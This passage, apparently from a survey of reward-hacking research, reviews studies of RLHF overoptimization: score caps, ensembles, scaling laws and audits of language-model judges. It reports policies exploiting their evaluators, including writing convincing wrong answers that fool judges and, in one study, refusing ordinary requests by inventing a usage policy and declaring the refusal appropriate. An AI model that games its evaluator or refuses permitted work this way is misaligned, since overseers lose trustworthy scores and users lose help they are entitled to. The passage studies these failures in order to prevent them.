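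Each ranking adds an inequality like a ≥ 3b, so a full ranking of all policies usually leaves fewer candidate rewards than the expert's example alone, and never more. If every random ranking eliminated half of the remaining wrong candidates, seven rankings would eliminate 99% of them. Real rankings overlap, so they would eliminate fewer.

The top-ranked demonstration also doesn't have to be the best possible one. If higher-ranked demonstrations have more of some feature, a reward learned from the rankings can keep rising for a policy that has more of it than any demonstration. Reward models for language models learn from comparisons in much the same way, so they can score a policy's answer above every human-written one. This extrapolation is useful until more of the feature is no longer better, at which point the policy starts exploiting the reward.

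Brown and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games without asking anyone for rankings. They trained a network to copy demonstrations from partly trained agents, made the copy act at random more and more often, and ranked its less random behaviour as better. Then they learned a reward from these rankings and trained a new policy on it.

| Task | Best demonstration | New policy |
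|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 |

The new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Its biggest win by far, in Q*bert, came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The experiment had treated the game's own score as the true reward, but that score was exploitable too.

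The other wins are probably real, though the figures are a little inflated because each comes from the best of three training runs. These results showed in 2019 that a policy could surpass its demonstrations without human rankings or access to the true reward. But the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, which leave far more room for improvement than a competent professional does, so the results are weak evidence about models that outscore human experts.

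### Training the policy to match the reference's score

A developer who distrusts scores above the reference can stop rewarding them. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Reward Calibration from Demonstration. For a prompt x, a policy answer y and a reference answer y_d, the policy's reward is

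−(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²

where R is the reward model's score. The highest possible reward is 0, for matching the reference's score exactly. If the reference scores 2, an answer that scores 5 earns −9, and so does one that scores −1.

In the first test with a single reward model, Llama 2 7B continued positive film reviews from their opening words. The reward model was a small classifier that scored how positive the text was. A larger Llama model then judged whether each continuation was positive and whether it seemed human-written.

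| Reviews by | Reward model's score | Positive (0 to 1) | Natural (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (the references) | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Starting model | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Model fine-tuned on the references | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Uncapped policy | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Uncapped policy with a light KL penalty | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Score-matching policy | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The uncapped policy reached almost the maximum reward, but the judge hardly ever took its reviews for human writing. Matching the references' score avoided this problem and produced more positive reviews than fine-tuning on the references did. But the policy with a light KL penalty outscored the human reviews by half a point and lost nothing on either rating. In this case, exceeding the references' score did harm only when the policy scored far above them. Rita and colleagues stress that finding the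 right penalty took many training runs, whereas score matching has no penalty to tune.

The second test used Reddit posts, and its references were summaries that annotators had preferred. The uncapped policy scored 5.64 against the references' 4.14, and the judge rated its summaries higher for success, factuality and naturalness. They were also longer, at 95 tokens against 40 (a token is a word or part of one), but the policy had not collapsed as it had with the film reviews.

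The score-matching policy earned 4.17, almost exactly the references' score, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens. They didn't resemble the references in length, and the judge found them about twice as verbose. When Rita and colleagues added length as a second target, the average fell to 39 tokens and the score stayed close at 4.23.

They caution that the judge is mainly useful for catching extreme failures. In the summary test, it rated the starting model more natural than the references (0.94 against 0.80), so small differences in these ratings mean little.

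The gap is larger in a third experiment, on Wikipedia articles, where the reward was the average log-probability that the original language model gave to each token. Human text scored −1.95. The uncapped policy reached −0.19 by repeating the same paragraph, and its naturalness rating was 0.01. The score-matching policy scored −1.94. Its naturalness rating of 0.33 was better than the starting model's 0.20 but well below the 0.73 for human text.

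Score matching, like any ceiling on reward, penalises the policy for improving on a poor reference. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that their method reproduces biases in the demonstrations.

### Setting the limit where the reward stops being useful

An evaluator may not become unreliable exactly at the reference's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) measure where it does. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and another measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a gold score that averaged other automatic measures of wording quality and variety.

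The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy's score on either reward increased. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. Both rewards compared the policy's line with a human reference, so using a reference in the evaluator did not prevent overoptimization.

They then trained policies to reach the proxy points and stay there. The weight on each reward rises while the policy is below the target, falls once it is above, and can become negative. Training otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Targets 10% lower led to faster early progress but a lower final gold score. Targets 10% higher also gave worse results, because the policy kept raising the rewards after they had stopped being useful. The best pair of targets for the two rewards together differed from the turning points found for each reward separately.

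Finding these points requires measuring true quality, or a stand-in for it, at several stages of training. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs, then developed a search that adjusts the targets within a single run but still needs repeated access to the gold score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a learned reward model, with a second model supplying the gold score. It uses the most conservative of several estimates of the turning point.

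### Rewards that level off

Developers can also let the reward keep rising above the reference, but by less and less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train the policy on

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and r_ref is its score for an answer by the starting model. The reward is therefore centred on the level at which training begins, not on an expert's level. This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce win rate again. A 3-point lead earns 0.95, and another 3 points add only 0.045, so the policy gains very little from chasing extreme scores.

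Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, once on the bounded reward and once on the raw reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained policy's answers against the starting model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% for the policy trained on the bounded reward and 0.1% for the one trained on the raw reward. When asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, the raw-reward policy wrote about "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm".

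They also checked the reward model's predicted win rates against DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed reasonably well up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, but higher predictions were unreliable. By the formula, 80% corresponds to a lead of only about 1.4 points, so a policy answer 3 points ahead would be well past the range where this reward model could be trusted.

Some of the benefit of capping rewards has little to do with exploitation. The training algorithm in the main experiments uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In a run with the larger Gemma2-9B, the raw reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate, whereas a policy that was only exploiting its evaluator would have kept the reward high.

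The bounded reward's advantage was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as training on the raw reward continued, while with the bounded reward it declined to near 0.62. Qwen3-4B did slightly better on the raw reward, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

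### What a cap costs

The simplest cap gives every answer above some score B the same reward, so training doesn't favor an excellent answer over one that just reaches B. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested such a cap and found that it reduced reward hacking. But erasing the differences among good answers also hurt performance, sometimes making it worse than with no cap.

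*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in Qwen3-1.7B, trained to follow instructions that a program can check. Ordinary training raised the score for satisfying the instructions from 22.2 to 41.4, but rated response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. The researchers then added a bonus based on a likelihood score, given only when that score lay between a lower and an upper bound. Quality held at 4.01, but the instruction score rose only to 28.8, an increase about a third as large as under ordinary training. Without the upper bound, quality dropped to 3.51 even though the likelihood score went up.

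The right place for a cap depends on the evaluator's errors. In the earlier example with 1% large errors, expected true quality peaked about 2.3 points above the reference, at a score near 3.3. A cap at that score would keep the gain and remove the incentive to push the score higher. A policy capped at the reference's score would, on average, be only as good as the reference, losing the entire gain. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, expected quality would keep rising with the score, so any cap would give up some quality. Telling which case applies requires the same independent measurement of quality that Moskovitz and colleagues needed.

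A cap at the reference's score doesn't rule out exploitation either. If two answers have the same score, the one that gains more from the evaluator's errors has lower true quality by the same margin. Suppose the evaluator gives 3 undeserved points for invented citations. An answer that is 3 points worse than an accurately scored reference could then use invented citations to match its score and earn the maximum reward.

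## Overoptimization experiments with a known true score

Placing a cap well requires an independent measurement of quality, which researchers can arrange in an experiment. An early study of this kind on language models found both a real improvement over human-written references and a collapse in quality that the reward model's score did not reflect.

### Human raters as the true score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The reference answers were the short summaries that posters had added to their own posts. Paid raters made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted reward models to these choices and shifted the scores so that the references averaged zero. They then trained a policy to raise its score under a KL penalty.

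Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that were longer than the references. Correcting for length lowered its preference rate by about five points, to about 65%. Raters gave the top mark on a seven-point scale to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the references.

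These references are easy to beat, because Reddit users wrote them quickly and not all of those users are good at summarizing. The references for news articles, which were the website's own highlights, were worse. Raters gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Much of that gap came from length. But when the researchers examined 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the opening sentences, they found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

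The researchers then trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and raters compared each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as the predicted preference for them kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The two final, successful policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18. At a divergence of 250, a policy summarized a complaint about a colleague who watches Netflix all day as "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a girlfriend's ex also mentioned a compromise offer.

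A drop in agreement between the reward model and human raters is only an ambiguous warning of overoptimization. The larger final reward model agreed with raters on 71% of pairs of summaries written by a starting model and 62% of pairs written by the trained policy, but agreement between raters also fell, from 69% to 60%. The trained policy's summaries were probably closer to each other in quality, so both the raters and the reward model found them harder to rank.

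Stiennon and colleagues also tried ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with the reference. Choosing the best of many summaries by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than choosing by a reward model trained on people's choices, and human preference peaked at a much lower level. In this experiment, comparing summaries with the reference text gave less protection against overoptimization than using the reward model.

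### A large model in place of the raters

Every point on such a curve requires many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model only to track quality.

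They set the starting model's average score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each method has its own a and b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

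Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when

d = e^(a/b − 1)

and the gold score there is b e^(a/b − 1).

With made-up values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, so the table assumes a proxy score of 0.5d.

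| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 57 | 3.77 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 6.08 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 7.07 | −0.42 |

The policies at divergences of 4 and 57 have the same true score, although the second has almost four times the proxy score. By a divergence of 148, the true score is no higher than it was before training.

Best-of-n is harder to overoptimize because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. It falls back to the starting model's level at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion candidates.

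Independent, normally distributed errors could not produce any of these declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after added length stops improving them.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have large effects because b appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raise the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.55.

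More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times had no effect, while using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's faults sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

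The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but, surprisingly, left the gold score unchanged. In effect, it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping earlier can still be useful, as it was for the film reviews that Rita and colleagues generated, but a developer has to know where to stop. These overoptimization experiments also showed no sign of the exploitation at near-zero divergence that heavy-tailed errors permit in theory. The policies deteriorated only after they had moved some distance from the initial policy.

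KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reaches the same gain at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when the true score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human raters, who judged the two methods' summaries about equally good at a given reward-model score.

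If developers keep collecting fresh judgments, they can retrain the proxy on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that if the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score is b d log k higher than with a single stage. In the example, four stages would add 1.24 at the distance where a single stage peaks at 0.90. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases.

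### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on human comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined whether overoptimization still occurs without a separate evaluator to exploit. They tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the human-written one in the dataset.

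The win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. Models with a loose KL constraint often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

When win rates replaced the gold score, the formula d(a − b log d) fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate more strongly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

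Length was an obvious possible cause of the overoptimization, since people tend to prefer longer summaries and DPO amplifies that preference. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model won more often when the comparison accounted for length, but it did worse than the ordinary model at small KL divergences. Its win rate still rose and then fell, so length was not the only bias the policy could exploit. The correction may even have made the overoptimization worse.

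The proposed explanation is that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's training objective only requires A and B to keep their relative probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies it perfectly, and so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C, an answer nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted substantial probability to answers outside the data.

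A DPO-trained model also has an implied reward, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely training has made each answer. For a given method and model size, this reward's accuracy in predicting human choices had no discernible relation to the win rate. A developer who monitored that accuracy would have missed both the improvement and the decline in win rate.

### Several reward models at once

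If one reward model badly overrates an answer, others may not, which is the reason for using an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

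Suppose four proxies score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 5. The average is 1.8, so the policy still raises its reward by exploiting one proxy. Taking the lowest score instead gives 1. The variance is 2.56, and subtracting half of it from the average gives 0.52, which is lower than any single proxy's score.

The researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among people. The two cautious combinations then showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 candidates, while the plain average did. All three reached final gold scores up to 75% higher than the average for single proxies. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

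Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. For example, the largest ones for the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

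Reward models with the same pretraining tended to make the same mistakes. When one of them selected an answer, the others also rated it highly, while models with different pretraining rated it significantly lower. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the last stage of training, and both beat single models. But all 25 reward models were trained on the same human choices, and they had some errors in common. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

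If all five proxies in the example above gave the bad answer a 5, the average and the lowest score would both be 5 and the variance would be zero, so none of the three combinations would protect against the error. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of quality would also be most confident in the errors that the most proxies shared.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues defined quality as their gold model's score. If that model gave wordy answers higher scores, wordiness counted as an improvement, and the same bias in an ensemble did not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the policies' outputs directly.

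Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and obtained gold scores similar to those from three separate models. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing nearly everything except the last layer should also leave the outputs with more errors in common than separate models would have. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save resources, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

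### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about them only from M comparisons, and its KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed K. If a given prompt makes a share p of all the answers relevant, the policy's average gain over the starting model is at most

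σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Either term can limit the gain. A policy with a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however many comparisons it learns from. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no specific information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

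With p = 0.01 and 3,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.9σ. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2σ. The KL divergence that the data justify also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies an increase of about 2.3, and a developer who optimizes further risks exploiting the proxy's errors for no gain. The formula gives an upper bound, so it levels off where the actual gold score may fall.

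A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The researchers then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all proxy sizes, with and without noise in the choices, the line in √(log M) explained 94.7% to 99.2%.

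Steeply diminishing returns to more data are well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the proposed formula when the choices were noisy. Without noise, the square root fit the two larger proxies better. Each fit uses ten reward models. The larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

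Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written rather than training policies, so their experiments leave out any new kinds of answers that reinforcement learning might discover. They also describe a more pessimistic model from the same year by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which optimizing an agent's goal over a very large set of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

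### When the gold score is wrong or missing

A gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a small proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it chose "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, a clear case of exploitation. From 30,000 it chose a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the search looks successful if judged by the gold score alone.

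Human raters can also err by preferring an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The synthetic design excludes this kind of error because it treats the gold model's choices as correct.

These experiments are probably biased in both directions. Gold and proxy models built from similar pretrained models probably share errors. If so, the experiments count some exploitation as improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work that trained a policy on one reward model and checked it with another that shared its pretraining. But many of the proxies were tiny. A proxy with 12 million parameters scoring a policy with 1.2 billion is a much weaker evaluator than a developer would choose, so it probably fails sooner.

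An overseer also needs gold scores to use the formulas, because fitting a and b requires them from several stages of training. The values of a and b depend on the reward model and its data, so they can't safely be carried over from one project to another. An overseer who saw only the proxy column of the table couldn't tell that training should have stopped at 2.24.

An overseer can do what Stiennon and colleagues did and ask people to compare a sample of answers at several stages. This need not be expensive, since with 400 comparisons for each version of a policy, a fall in the win rate from 65% to 55% is nearly three standard errors, enough to notice. But the method works only if the raters can tell which answer is better. If they make the same mistakes as the reward model, the measured win rate will also keep rising after the true score has peaked.

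## Language-model judges tested against hidden answer keys

When a problem has a single correct answer, researchers can check a judge against a hidden answer key without relying on anyone's opinion. Neither the policy nor the judge sees the key, and researchers use it only to count correct answers. Chenyu Zhou ran such an audit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

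Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each training question, then graded them without a reference. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Zhou then compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 new questions with the answer key to measure how reliable they were.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
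| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

The last figure comes from one of three runs, and the others in that column are averages. A developer who saw only the first row would think the model had improved a great deal. The judge was already wrong about half of all answers before training, so training made an existing problem worse.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and required a short answer in a fixed format. As a result, the model gave many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

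### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting the accuracy leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap is (1 − a)f − am. Since f is at most 1 and am is never negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. After training, it averaged 0.735.

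| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A judge can't overrate a policy by much if the policy is nearly always right. The risk of overrating is greatest on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability. Accuracy can be low even with reasoning on. When a smaller Qwen3 model wrote programs this way, 30% were correct, and the gap between the judge's score and actual accuracy was 0.275 before any training. But the most dramatic figures come from small models doing school mathematics without reasoning, and they are weak evidence of how large the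 gap would be for a frontier model.

The ceilings in the table use accuracy before training, so they hold only if training doesn't make the policy less accurate.

### The control trained on correct answers

To test whether the judge's approval caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 3 points. In the matching run with the judge as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The training algorithm alone therefore doesn't explain the inflation. But the policy improved little in so short a run even with perfect rewards, so its failure to improve under the judge is less surprising.

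The policy had learned to write more convincing mistakes. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than those that had fooled it before training, so a preference for longer answers can't explain this result.

Exploitation also depended on chance. When Gemma 3 12B acted as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

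### Judges that share a blind spot

Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training. Comparing their scores with the model's own can help show whether the model had only learned to exploit its own scoring.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
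| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A panel that required three judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run, hardly fewer than Llama accepted alone. It accepted 65% on average over three runs.

The panel unanimously approved about 64% of the correct answers, so its approval barely separated right from wrong. With 20% of answers correct, the chance that a unanimously approved answer is correct is

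0.20 × 0.64 / (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.55) ≈ 0.23

Three approvals thus raise the probability from 20% to 23%. Before training, they would have raised it from 21% to 31%.

Zhou attributes this to judges scoring how plausible an answer looks when they have no reference. If a more plausible answer is more likely to pass every judge, no voting rule that counts approvals in an answer's favour can avoid the problem. Training against all three judges at once made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

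A formula from survey statistics estimates that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the formula makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of any panel on that benchmark, at 93%, so a panel can be accurate even when its members' agreement adds little evidence beyond a single verdict.

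*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. People often read these sentence pairs differently, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings. Neither study trained a policy against its panel.

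Judges can also share blind spots on open-ended tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a small judge that reasons before it scores. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores, which were very high. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained model was refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that each request supposedly violated, and then declaring its own refusal appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, another stronger judge, which preferred the trained model's creative-writing answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

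Using the policy's own consensus in place of the answer key is no safer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders, describes a training run in which the policy was rewarded for giving the answer that most of its samples agreed on. Over about 260 training steps, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the rewards kept rising.

### A judge that answers first

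When told to solve each problem itself and to reject answers when unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers on a 128-question subset. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to its own answer first, since the policy's answer stayed visible throughout. The matching rule may also have helped, because it stops the judge from accepting an answer that differs from its own. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs.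 This prevented exploitation but left the policy's accuracy about the same.

Having the judge reach its own answer independently works only if it can solve the task. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7%. The same model solved about 20% as a policy with its reasoning restricted. The remedy's clearest success therefore came with a judge far more capable than the policy it was judging.

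On programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first helped only the more capable judge. Zhou ran best-of-16 on programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. When the same model was the judge, the chosen programs' pass rate exceeded their true success rate by 0.59. Committing first raised this gap to 0.64, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

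A commit-first judge also can't recognise a policy that surpasses it. If the judge solves 70% of the problems and the policy solves all of them, the judge will reject 30% of the policy's answers even though they are correct. A policy that copied the judge's answers, including its mistakes, would pass every time. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a similar result on a task where the judge's own answer was wrong. One of two runs settled at exactly the judge's score on the held-out checks, 0.667, and the other ended above it.

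The method also needs answers that either match or don't, because an essay or a treatment plan can differ from the judge's version and be just as good.

### Judge strength and the capability gap

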